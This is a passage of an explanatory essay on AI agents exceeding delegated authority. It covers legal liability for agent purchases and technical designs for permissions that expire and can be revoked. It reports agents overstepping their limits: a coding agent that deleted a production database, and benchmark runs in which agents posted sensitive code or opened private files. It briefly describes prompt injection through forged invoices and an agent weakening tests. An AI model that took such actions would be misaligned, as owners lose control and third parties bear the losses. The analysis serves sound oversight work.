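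Crane also published the agent's explanation, which he calls a confession. In it, the agent says it guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system, and that it broke a rule against destructive commands. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* sensibly advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. Models produce such explanations after the event, and they may not describe what actually caused the act. Still, the wording of the rule the agent quoted is informative. It forbids destructive *git* commands, and git is a program for tracking versions of code. Deleting storage through a hosting company's interface isn't a git command, so the text may not have covered what the agent did, though a sensible employee would have seen that the reason for the rule applied.

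No stop control could have helped, because nobody can notice and cancel a single request in nine seconds. Any check had to come before the agent acted. Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't supply by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

He blames Cursor and Railway. Railway deserves much of the blame, since a token for managing web addresses should not be able to delete a database. But his own company had left the token where the agent could read it, and had no recent backup anywhere else. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so he could have known about this risk. PocketOS's customers, who had to face people without bookings, had no way of knowing any of this. Railway's chief executive later helped restore the data, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

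### How often agents exceed their authority

Two incidents are a poor guide to how often agents exceed their authority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), mainly from Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, tried to measure this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases and rebuilt each one as a task with simulated services and invented data. They then created 242 more tasks by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent.

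Each task comes with an *authorization contract*, which consists of the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing the job, and a list of acts outside the instruction. An agent exceeds its authority if it performs any act on the list, whether or not harm follows. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. That run counts as both a completed task and a violation.

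The test environment doesn't block the listed acts, so only the instruction restrains the agent, similar to most lines of the Friday report. The agent can always finish the task without breaking the limits. It can also message a simulated user, who approves what the instruction covers, refuses anything on the list and otherwise volunteers nothing.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. They ran each model at low and high *reasoning effort* (how much it works through a problem before acting) and in three *harnesses* (the software that supplies a model's tools and basic instructions). They ran 286 tasks in each of the 24 combinations, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another AI model judged the results and agreed with a human checker about violations in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

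| Condition | Runs in which the agent exceeded its authority |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Best combination (GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort) | 10.5% |
| Worst combination (GLM 5.3, high effort) | 26.6% |
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Listed act causes direct harm / causes none | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task / ordinary pressures | 17.6% / 23.5% |
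| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

More reasoning made no overall difference. The gap between harmful and harmless acts could be chance, but the gap between planted instructions and ordinary pressures is much less likely to be. Developers have worked hard to make models resist attackers, which may be why ordinary pressures now cause more trouble. Anyone who has run a standing authority would recognise several of these pressures. One is an old instruction that still seems to apply although its circumstances have changed, like an order to pay rent on a flat the tenant has left. Another is a standing setting that conflicts with a new request. A third is so much material that the agent loses track of an early limit, which is how Yue explains her own case.

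Agents exceeded their authority in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so an owner who checks only that the Friday report has arrived would miss nearly all the violations. Agents also exceeded their authority in some runs they failed to complete. While looking for a quarterly target figure in its workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched other folders, opened a private finance file and then ran out of steps.

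The result for agents that consulted the user is encouraging but hard to interpret. A task with an obvious limit may both prompt a question and discourage a violation, and the statistical adjustments covered only the model, harness, effort and type of work. The simulated user also never got tired and never approved a listed act, whereas a real owner answering her fortieth question of the day might approve one. Agents also differ widely in how often they ask. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 45.6% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models ask less often when they are acting than their own judgments suggest they should, so a model that can explain an escalation rule correctly may still not follow it.

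Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built the tasks around situations that had already led agents astray, so the rate for ordinary errands is probably lower. But they counted only the acts on each list, so they may have missed other ways that agents exceeded their instructions. The 19.2% figure is better evidence that written limits are unreliable than it is of how often they fail in daily use.

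It is even weaker evidence about overnight work, because each run was limited to five minutes and 35 steps, too short to reveal a failure that develops over hours or across several sessions. The tests did not include OpenClaw, and human reviewers checked only 35 of the 286 tasks for quality.

### How long agents run and how often people step in

In early 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. A typical *turn*, the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping, lasts about 45 seconds, according to the summary in jc-aiwiki. The longest turns are growing quickly. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from somewhat under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

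As people gain experience with agents, they approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. Use of automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. The interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, much as a captain does with a trusted officer. This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent while watching it, but it offers no protection while the user is asleep.

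gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that interventions by Anthropic's own staff also fell, from an average of 5.4 per session in August to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct, but the figures can't show whether they also missed more.

A newer study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and reports that Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. These sessions were interactive, so the study provides little evidence about scheduled runs that start while the owner is away. OpenClaw's default settings at least show how long its developers will let an agent work. They allow a single attempt by the model to last 48 hours, but the scheduler limits isolated jobs to 60 minutes.

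Anthropic's earlier study also found that people had some part in 73% of agents' actions and that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, according to the engineering blog tianpan.co. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions overnight would take about four that its owner could not undo. Most of those would presumably be no worse than a sent email, and the rate could differ for agents that work overnight, which may have a different mix of tasks.

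## AI agents that buy and trade: who bears the loss

When an agent deletes its owner's email, the loss usually stays with the owner. A purchase is more complicated because it also involves a seller, who may want to keep the money, and the bank that sent it. Courts faced an extreme version of this problem before AI agents could make purchases.

### Quoine v B2C2

On 19 April 2017, a trading program belonging to B2C2, an English company, sold the cryptocurrency Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Nobody on either side started or approved the trades. The Singapore Court of Appeal decided whether the trades were binding in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

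Quoine ran the Singapore exchange where the trades took place and placed most of the buy and sell offers on it. On 13 April it changed some passwords but forgot to update its quoting program, so the program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges and stopped making offers. Over the next six days the list of open offers shrank. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ETH might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ETH for them at the best price available.

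By then B2C2 had the best price. Maxime Boonen, the director who had written almost all of B2C2's software, had set a fallback price for it to use when the exchange had too few offers. He first set the price very high, then lowered it to 50 BTC per ETH, and finally to 10. The market rate was around 0.04. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 BTC for ETH worth about 12 BTC.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible. A risk notice on its website warned that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the judges found nothing in the contract that let it do so.

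Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what the other side knew or ought to have known when the contract was made, and here nobody knew about the trades until afterwards.

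Four of the five judges looked instead at what Boonen knew. His program was *deterministic*, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so its behaviour reflected his choices. They asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set the price to exploit such a mistake. They counted anything he learned up to the moment of the trade. A programmer who discovers the other side's error and leaves the program running to profit from it therefore cannot rely on having been unaware of the error when he wrote the program.

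The majority accepted the trial judge's findings that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, that he thought such a trade unlikely, and that he knew nothing of Quoine's fault. They also thought the two borrowers had been wrong about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract. Quoine lost on both grounds and was liable for damages.

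Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. B2C2 itself had attributed them to a fault the next morning, in an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", thought a court should be able to undo a bargain that any trader would at once recognise as an error, if nobody had relied on it in the meantime, and he would have considered the same remedy if a mouse had eaten through Quoine's cable.

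The majority's rule awkwardly gives traders a small reason not to watch their programs. If Boonen had been watching the market and had understood what was going wrong, he could have lost the right to the windfall by letting the program continue. Because he wasn't watching, B2C2 kept its claim. The rule treats a trader who deliberately avoids finding out as if he knew, but it doesn't treat a trader who is merely asleep that way. A navy captain, by contrast, has good reason to find out what his officers do at night.

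Mance's approach avoids that problem but leaves sellers unsure for a time whether a sale is final. Here, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that those sales should prevent a cancellation, but in another case such sales might. The majority's result was also reasonably fair to Quoine, whose oversight caused the trouble and whose own terms made the trades final, though B2C2's gain of 3,000 Bitcoin is harder to justify.

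The judgment is an uncertain guide to AI agents because much of its reasoning depends on the program being deterministic. A language model may respond differently to the same instruction on different days, and no programmer chose the price it will accept. The owner who wrote the instruction and the developer who trained the model may never have thought about the seller. The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own. Until it does, if an agent overpays, a court following the majority might well find that nobody had the necessary knowledge and hold the owner to the deal.

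### Contracts that no person reads

American law clearly allows software to make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, is now law in nearly every state. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. An *electronic agent* is any program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person's review, so the term covers an AI shopping agent as well as a vending machine's software.

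Under Section 9, an electronic record binds a person if it was her act, and the drafters' comments treat a program as the tool of whoever uses it. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously rather than automatically, and left courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

These rules establish that a contract can exist, but not whether the buyer can get out of it. Under Section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program can get out of the contract if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must promptly report the error, return the goods as instructed and take no benefit from them. This protects a shopper who types 11 when she means 1 on a website with no confirmation page.

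It is doubtful whether the section protects her when her own agent orders 11, because it refers to an error made by the individual. She could argue that if the agent's purchase counts as her act, so should its error. That seems fair, but the seller could answer that her agent was given a confirmation page and clicked through it.

In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. It attributes an automated system's action to whoever the parties agreed on or, failing that, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A surprising result does not by itself break that link. But a further article protects the user from some surprises. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side may not rely on an action if:

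1. the user could not reasonably have expected it; and
2. the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

This would have given Quoine's customers a better argument, since they would not have needed to prove a mistake about a term of the contract. The customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate. They would still have needed to prove that B2C2 should have known this, and the two sides would probably have argued again about whether Boonen's knowledge the next morning counted. The article is more useful when the seller is a person. A shopkeeper who receives an order for 400 umbrellas from a customer's household agent should probably ask before sending them.

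### Is the purchase "unauthorised"?

A buyer who can't get her money back from the seller may try her bank. Suppose an American customer gives an agent her bank login and asks it to buy a vacuum cleaner for no more than $200, but it buys one for $900.

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' accounts, limits her losses only if the transfer was *unauthorised*. Under section 1005.2(m), that requires three things:

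1. A person other than the consumer initiated the transfer.
2. That person had no actual authority to initiate it.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer *furnished* the person who made it with the means of access to her account, such as a card or a code. This exception ends once she tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised.

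The first requirement, that a person other than her initiated the transfer, is hard to meet. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. If the agent is simply her tool, then she initiated the transfer herself. Her better argument is that the company running the agent initiated it, since a company counts as a person. The $200 limit helps her with the second requirement, because nobody had authority to spend $900. The third requirement, that she received no benefit, is harder for her while she still has the vacuum cleaner.

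The biggest obstacle for the customer is the exception for furnished access, because she gave the company her login. The regulation's official commentary covers a very similar case. A consumer who lets a relative or colleague use her card is fully liable if that person spends more than she allowed, until she notifies the bank. *AI in banking*, published by Backbase, which sells software to banks, gives the example of someone who hands a friend a payment card to buy a sandwich and finds that the friend has bought a Tesla. On the present wording, the customer would probably bear the loss for the vacuum cleaner too.

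*New Reg E Liability* (Lande, January 2026) warns banks that AI tools could dramatically increase their liability under the regulation. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law in court. They might argue that a customer never furnished the means to spend $900 if she gave the agent a payment credential that should have worked only up to $200, though this argument isn't available if she handed over her full login.

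Under the exception, she also has to notify the bank when she withdraws her permission. Telling the agent to stop, or deleting its app, does not do this. If the company still has her login and uses it, the bank can treat the payment as authorised until she contacts the bank.

If a hacker steals the login from the agent's company, however, the customer never furnished it to the hacker, so the transfer looks like an ordinary unauthorised one. Her loss is then limited, to $50 in the best case, if she reports it promptly. She can lose much more if she fails to report a transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. That may not be long enough for failures involving agents. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, reports that in a security firm's record of 59 AI agent incidents, the median incident took 70 days to come to light. But many of those incidents may not have involved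 payments, and a missing $900, which shows up on a bank statement, is easier to notice than a leaked file.

Separate rules for credit cards limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use counts as authorised if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority, so a cardholder who gave an agent her card details faces much the same difficulty.

### The banks' new terms

Large American banks moved to restrict AI agents without waiting for a court ruling. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that in October 2026 the banks found personal AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. Citi announced that it did not let outside agents log in or make transactions, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Bank of America limited agents' access until it could determine who is liable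 for payments they authorise, and JPMorgan Chase also planned to block them.

In November several banks changed what happens when a customer lets an agent in anyway. Inteligencia (2026), in *AI Agent Liability*, relays a TechCrunch report of 18 November on three of them:

- Citi made customers responsible for whatever happens through an outside AI tool that they have given access to their accounts. This includes what hackers do if they break into the tool or it leaks the customer's login.
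- PNC changed its terms to make customers responsible for what outside agents do with their accounts.
- Citizens sent its customers a similar warning by email.

The banks say they will not reverse transactions that an automated assistant started, even mistaken ones. Truist has made similar changes. Its customer notice, *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking*, lists a new section on "Client AI Agents" and amended terms on unauthorised transactions, including those made through the payment service Zelle.

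Terms like Citi's add little to the regulation when the agent itself makes a mistake, because the regulation already leaves most of that loss with a customer who shared her login. The part about hackers is much more doubtful, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. If a theft from the agent's company is an unauthorised transfer, Citi can't make the customer pay for it by changing its user agreement. But customers may not know this, and some will read the terms and never make a claim. California is now examining whether the big banks are shifting these losses unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

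Citi's customers can use the bank's own AI agents without taking on the extra liability. Citi has a good reason for the difference, because it can test its own agents and see what they were told to do. It also has a commercial reason to discourage the use of outside agents. Albu reports that banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest. Making outside agents riskier to use protects customers from bad agents, but it also protects the bank from agents that would get customers more interest at its expense.

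Other companies have gone the opposite way. American Express is extending its purchase protection to transactions by AI agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. In return, the agent must stay within spending limits and other boundaries the cardholder has set, and it gets a substitute credential instead of her card number. American Express can promise more because it knows more about what the customer allowed.

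### Signed mandates

Most banks can see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Several companies are developing payment protocols that would give banks a record of both.

In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, one of the best-known protocols for purchases by AI agents. It uses *mandates*, which are cryptographically signed digital statements, so anyone can check who signed them and whether they have since been altered. A buyer who is present signs a *cart mandate* for the exact goods and price. A buyer who will be absent signs an *intent mandate* beforehand, setting out what the agent may buy. Google calls the buyer's conditions "rules of engagement" in its announcement, and gives the example of an instruction to buy concert tickets the moment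 they go on sale.

| | What it covers | For the concert tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | A description of the purchase, limits on price and time, and particular sellers or products if the buyer names them | Two tickets for Saturday, up to $300, before midnight on Friday |
| Left to the agent | Which offer within those limits to accept, and when | The seats, the seller and the moment of purchase |
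| Kept as evidence | The signed intent, the contents of the cart with the seller's signature, and a payment record showing that an agent acted while the buyer was absent | Proof of what she allowed and what the agent bought |

An intent mandate is a standing authority with a written scope. It would quickly settle the facts of the vacuum cleaner dispute, since anyone could compare the $200 limit with the $900 price. Better still, software could make that comparison beforehand and refuse the payment.

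A mandate would help less if the agent bought two seats behind a pillar for $290. The purchase would be within every limit, but the buyer would be unhappy because she never thought to mention the view. The mandate proves what she signed, which may be the agent's own summary of her request, and people often approve such summaries without much thought. It doesn't record why the agent chose those seats over better ones at the same price. One reason might be that the agent's developer earns commission from the seller, which the buyer would want to know.

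The evidence also does not determine who pays. Under the present reading of Regulation E, clear proof that the agent exceeded its limit might not help a customer who gave it access. Mandates will protect buyers only if banks or lawmakers attach refund rights to them.

### Who should pay?

The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, said in 2026 that AI agents are not independent actors. This fits the older idea that a program is somebody's tool. California has put part of that idea into law. According to Vogel, companies there can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. Treating the agent as a tool rules out blaming the agent, but it doesn't settle which of the people and companies involved should pay.

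The case for charging the *user* is that she chose the agent, told it what to do and enjoys the time it saves. Only she knows whether she wanted the goods. If someone else always paid, she would have less reason to set sensible limits, and a dishonest customer could blame her agent for any purchase she regretted. These are good reasons to hold her to purchases within the limits she set, even bad ones such as seats behind a pillar. They are weaker when the agent ignored a clear limit, because she can't inspect or repair the model. Agents ignored such limits in roughly a fifth of the runs that Zhang and colleagues tested.

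The agent's provider sees the same failure happen to many users, can fix it for all of them, and can spread the cost of the remaining mistakes through its prices. Vogel describes an investor who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. He had asked only for a search, but it booked a table and left him with a $200 cancellation fee. It is hard to see what he should have done differently. But making providers pay is harder when several are involved. Someone who runs OpenClaw on her own computer, with another company's model and an add-on written by a stranger, may have no single provider to ask for compensation. A provider that had to pay for every disappointing purchase would also make its agent ask so many questions that few people would use it.

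The merchant can often undo the purchase at the lowest cost, for example by taking back an unopened vacuum cleaner. It also designs the website, and should bear the loss if it has set a trap for agents, such as a hidden instruction to choose the most expensive model. An honest merchant that delivered exactly what the agent ordered has a strong claim to payment, especially if the order was for a concert seat that then went unused. It usually can't know that the buyer set a spending limit below the price unless it can read the agent's mandate.

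Banks can afford to refund customers first, as British banks do with direct debits, but British banks can then seek repayment from a business they have vetted. An American bank may not even be able to tell that an agent is using a customer's password. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* lists how to confirm an agent's authority and who absorbs the loss as the two major open questions for banks. The question of who absorbs the loss can't be answered well until banks know how to confirm an agent's authority.

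A fair arrangement would therefore depend on what the bank could check. If the customer gave an agent her password, the bank should cover theft, as the law already seems to require, but it has a reasonable case for refusing to cover the agent's mistakes. If the bank accepted a mandate with a $200 limit and then paid $900, it should refund her at once and recover the money from whichever company let the payment through. This would cost the banks money, but it would also give them a reason to refuse payments over the limit and give customers a reason to stop sharing their passwords.

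## Permissions that expire and can be withdrawn: technical designs

A bank can refuse a payment above a buyer's $200 limit only if it receives the limit in a form its software can check. A signed mandate provides this for a single purchase. An agent that works every night for months needs a permission that lasts longer, and its owner needs a way to end it. Researchers published several designs for such permissions in 2026. The designs for granting authority, limiting it and letting it expire are almost entirely unimplemented, but some ways of withdrawing it have been tested in running software.

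### Why an ordinary login fits badly

When a person logs in to a website, the site gives her browser a token and, for a limited time, treats whoever holds it as her. OAuth, the standard that lets one app read a user's calendar in another, extends this to software. The user agrees once, and the app receives a token that specifies what it may do.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that a token's contents stay fixed after issue. An agent that runs in June with a token from March has March's permissions, even if the company has since changed its rules. OAuth also works poorly when agents pass work to other agents. If a coding agent asks a ticketing agent to file a report for a developer, the system needs nested tokens.

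Tokens also tend to permit more than the issuer wants done. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of an agent permitted to issue refunds up to a certain amount, whose token can't encode that a manager must approve some of them or that none should go out during a particular week. Employers have long given staff permissions this loose. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, explains why that was tolerable: an employee who is able and allowed to do something may still hold back because it seems wrong in the circumstances or could get him fired. An agent has no career to protect, so its permission has to set more of the limits.

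### AgentBound: a new permission for each run

Suppose a shop owner wants an agent to manage her advertising at 3 a.m. every day. AgentBound, the design in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates her lasting consent from the permission the agent uses on a particular night.

1. She signs a *standing delegation*, which names the agent, the most it may do, how often it runs and when the delegation expires. The agent can't use this document to do anything on a website.
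2. At 3 a.m. the AgentBound service checks that the standing delegation is still valid and fetches her current rules, known as a *constitution*.
3. The service issues a *task delegation* for this run only. It expires soon and identifies the exact version of her rules.
4. Before each act, the agent submits a description of what it wants to do, to what, with which details, at what risk and in what circumstances.
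5. The service checks the act against the delegation, the owner's rules and the site's *action contract*, which describes what the act would change on the site and whether anyone could undo it.
6. Each check produces a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest one wins.
7. The agent and then the service sign a *governance receipt*, which records the act, the verdicts and the versions of the rules behind them.

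In a sample receipt, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. The delegation permits it, but version 3 of the owner's rules requires a review, so the campaign waits for a person's approval. Approval can satisfy a review but can't override a denial. If the delegation had not covered campaigns, the owner would have had to sign a new delegation.

If the owner tightens her rules, the next run uses the new version. These rules are applied by software outside the model, unlike the limits in OpenClaw's text file. If she withdraws the standing delegation, the service issues no more task delegations, and any still in use soon expire.

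A receipt lets an auditor fetch the old rules and rerun the decision without trusting the agent's account of it. But the rerun still uses the agent's original description of the act, so if the agent wrongly described an expensive campaign as low-risk, the rerun would reach the same wrong answer.

The design assumes that nobody has stolen the signing keys or tampered with the service, and that every consequential act passes through the service. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request straight to the hosting company, so AgentBound could not have checked it unless PocketOS had also kept its access tokens out of the agent's reach.

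AgentBound is not designed to defend against *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in a web page or email to manipulate an agent. It would still stop a manipulated agent from doing anything the rules forbid, because the checks don't depend on why the agent proposed the act. But suppose the rules allow payments of up to £200 to any supplier, and a forged invoice leads the agent to send £150 to a thief. All three checks could pass, and the receipt would record the payment as properly authorised.

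The designers have also specified a set of tests for systems of this kind, but they have not yet reported any results.

### Delegation envelopes

An owner also has to decide how much an agent may do without asking. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call this set of acts a *delegation envelope*. Its fixed form is:

D = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

Here A is every act available to the agent, and the envelope D contains each act a that passes all four tests:

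- σ (meaning): the act is what the user asked for.
- ε (evidence): the agent relied on permitted, up-to-date information.
- π (method): the agent followed an approved procedure.
- ι (authority): the institution allows this agent to do it.

The agent may perform acts inside the envelope, must ask about those at the boundary, and must either refer those outside it to someone else or leave them alone.

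In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent rebooks an employee's trip because a meeting has moved. It may reserve a new fare without approval if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare is at most $200 higher. If the other conditions are met, the agent reserves a fare that is $140 higher but needs approval for one that is $260 higher. An increase of $195 satisfies the formula, but the agent is supposed to ask about increases close to the cap. The formula doesn't define "close", so the owner has to choose a margin, such as $10.

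An agent often can't be certain that an act passes the tests, for instance if the employee has two trips that week. The probabilistic form allows for this:

D = { a ∈ A : Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a)) }

R(a) measures how serious the act is, and α is the required confidence, which never falls as seriousness rises. Suppose the probabilities of passing the four tests are 99%, 98%, 99% and 97%. If the results are independent, the probability of passing all four is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.932. The table applies that figure to three acts, with thresholds invented for illustration.

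| Act | Confidence required | Where 0.932 falls |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a message to the traveller | 0.80 | Inside: go ahead |
| Reserve the new fare | 0.93 | At the edge: ask |
| Cancel the old flight | 0.99 | Outside: refer to a person |

To reach 0.99 overall, the agent would need to be about 99.75% sure of each test, so serious acts will usually be referred to a person. That is probably right, but it depends on where the probabilities come from. If the agent estimates them itself, overconfidence will expand the range of acts it may take without asking a person.

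Acts that are acceptable one by one can also be unacceptable together. A company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted. An agent could rebook 30 trips at an extra $190 each and spend $5,700 without exceeding the cap. Armesto and Kolb add a condition on whole sequences of acts, which requires software to track what the agent has already done. They have not tested any of this in a working system.

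### When the agent itself changes

The London dealer whom the museum trusted to choose its pottery could not send someone else to do it. An AI agent, however, can in effect become a different buyer without its owner noticing. Its developer may replace the model, someone may give it new tools, and the agent may save notes that change how it behaves later. A New Zealand clinic should write a new medical standing order when the issuer leaves, and there is a similar case for deciding again whether to give an agent permission when the agent has changed.

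In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe a coding agent with permission to find out why a test is failing. It saves some untrusted output as a rule for future work, replaces a test that ran on the user's computer with one that uses the internet, and passes the next stage to a sub-agent that releases software. If the permission continues unchanged, later versions of the agent could use the company's code, passwords and live systems, although the user assessed only the first version. The table summarizes the six kinds of change they think a system should watch for.

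| What changes | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The developer replaces the model | Reassess the agent; continue only if the owner allowed such a change |
| Tools and access | The agent gains a new online service | Work out again what it can do; narrow its authority or ask |
| Delegation | The agent creates a sub-agent | Give the sub-agent only what its task needs |
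| Stage of the task | The agent moves from drafting an email to sending it | Require permission for the new stage |
| Sources it relies on | Text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction | Track where the text came from; review serious acts |
| Safeguards | The approval rule becomes weaker | Stop until someone outside the agent's control approves |

In this design, the owner sets two limits at the start. A *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change after which the permission stays valid. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent's next act would have been harmless. An *effect ceiling* sets the most the agent may do under that permission. An agent that performs well can earn more freedom below the ceiling, but only the owner can raise the ceiling. OpenClaw's social media agent, for example, could start posting without review only if the owner had included unreviewed posts under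 the ceiling from the start.

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under stated assumptions, no change to the agent can take it past the ceiling. The core of the proof is a chain in which ⊆ means "is contained in":

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ current authority ⊆ ceiling

Software outside the agent can enforce the last two links by comparing lists. The first link is harder to enforce, because a request may do more than it appears to. At PocketOS, the deletion Railway carried out included the backups. A monitor without that information would have approved a smaller deletion than the one that took place.

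The design will also sometimes stop useful work. If the developer replaces the model at midnight and the owner has not allowed for this, the 3 a.m. run won't happen. Memory is especially hard to handle, because if any new note ended an agent's permission, an agent that saves notes every night would be suspended every night. But if no note did, hostile text could become a permanent instruction. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often either problem would arise.

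Authority may also need to shrink when the agent stays the same but its surroundings change. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested in ordinary markets. During a severe disruption, those tests are weak evidence of how it will behave, so it should lose some authority, perhaps by having to get approval for each trade.

In this design, every change in authority gets a new number, called an *epoch*. An order approved under epoch 41 might wait in a queue while new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and starts epoch 42. Before sending the order to the broker, the software checks its epoch and rejects the order because the number is out of date. Shajari tested this in running software, but only with a simulated broker.

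### Withdrawing authority while work is in progress

An agent may have created sub-agents, scheduled jobs and placed orders in another company's queue by the time its owner stops it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why cancelling the agent's token does not necessarily stop any of these. A sub-agent may have its own token. A payment company may have checked the original token when it accepted an order and may not check it again before paying.

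The common protocols for sending a cancellation do not guarantee that the work will stop. *Airlock* (2026) compares several of them. Under the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, the program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other, the receiver tries to cancel but does not guarantee success.

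Zhu and Wang aim for *quiescence*, a state in which the withdrawn authority can cause no new acts. It requires that:

- every system able to carry out an act now refuses requests made under the old authority
- every relevant act that a system accepted before it began refusing has a receipt
- every leftover job or message has ended, can no longer have any effect, or has moved to another valid authority

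Their protocol reaches this state in six steps:

1. **Cut.** A central ledger retires the authority's current number, say 7, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. The ledger also fixes the list of systems to check and messages to trace.
2. **Find.** The protocol identifies every job, token and sub-agent that relies on authority 7.
3. **Fence.** Each system that can carry out an act starts refusing requests under authority 7.
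4. **Trace.** The systems account for each message between them by its own identifier. Otherwise, two systems could both correctly report an empty queue while an order was travelling from one to the other.
5. **Report.** Each system signs a statement of what it has finished, refused or still holds.
6. **Decide.** A verifier combines the statements into a verdict of *quiescent*, *not quiescent* (something is still live) or *indeterminate* (evidence is missing). A timeout never counts as success.

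### One agent, two sub-agents and a pending payment

Suppose the owner of a small firm lets an agent settle invoices overnight. At 2:00 a.m. the agent passes a £1,200 invoice to a payments sub-agent, which queues the payment with a payment company for release at 2:15. The agent also asks a bookkeeping sub-agent to finish matching the month's receipts, a job the firm's accountant has separately authorised. At 2:05 the owner discovers the invoice is forged and withdraws the agent's authority.

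| At 2:05 a.m. | If she only stops the agent and cancels its token | If every system follows the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Stops | Stops |
| Payments sub-agent | Can continue if it has its own token | Can't make payments, because the fence refuses them |
| Bookkeeping sub-agent | May continue under the withdrawn authority | Continues only under the accountant's authority, after a fresh check |
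| £1,200 payment | Goes out at 2:15 | The payment company refuses to release it at 2:15 |

The payment company can install its fence only after it learns of the cut. If the cut happens at 2:05:00 and the fence is in place at 2:05:04, a payment released at 2:05:02 still stands. The company issues a receipt for that payment, and the verdict can be "quiescent" even though the £1,200 has been paid.

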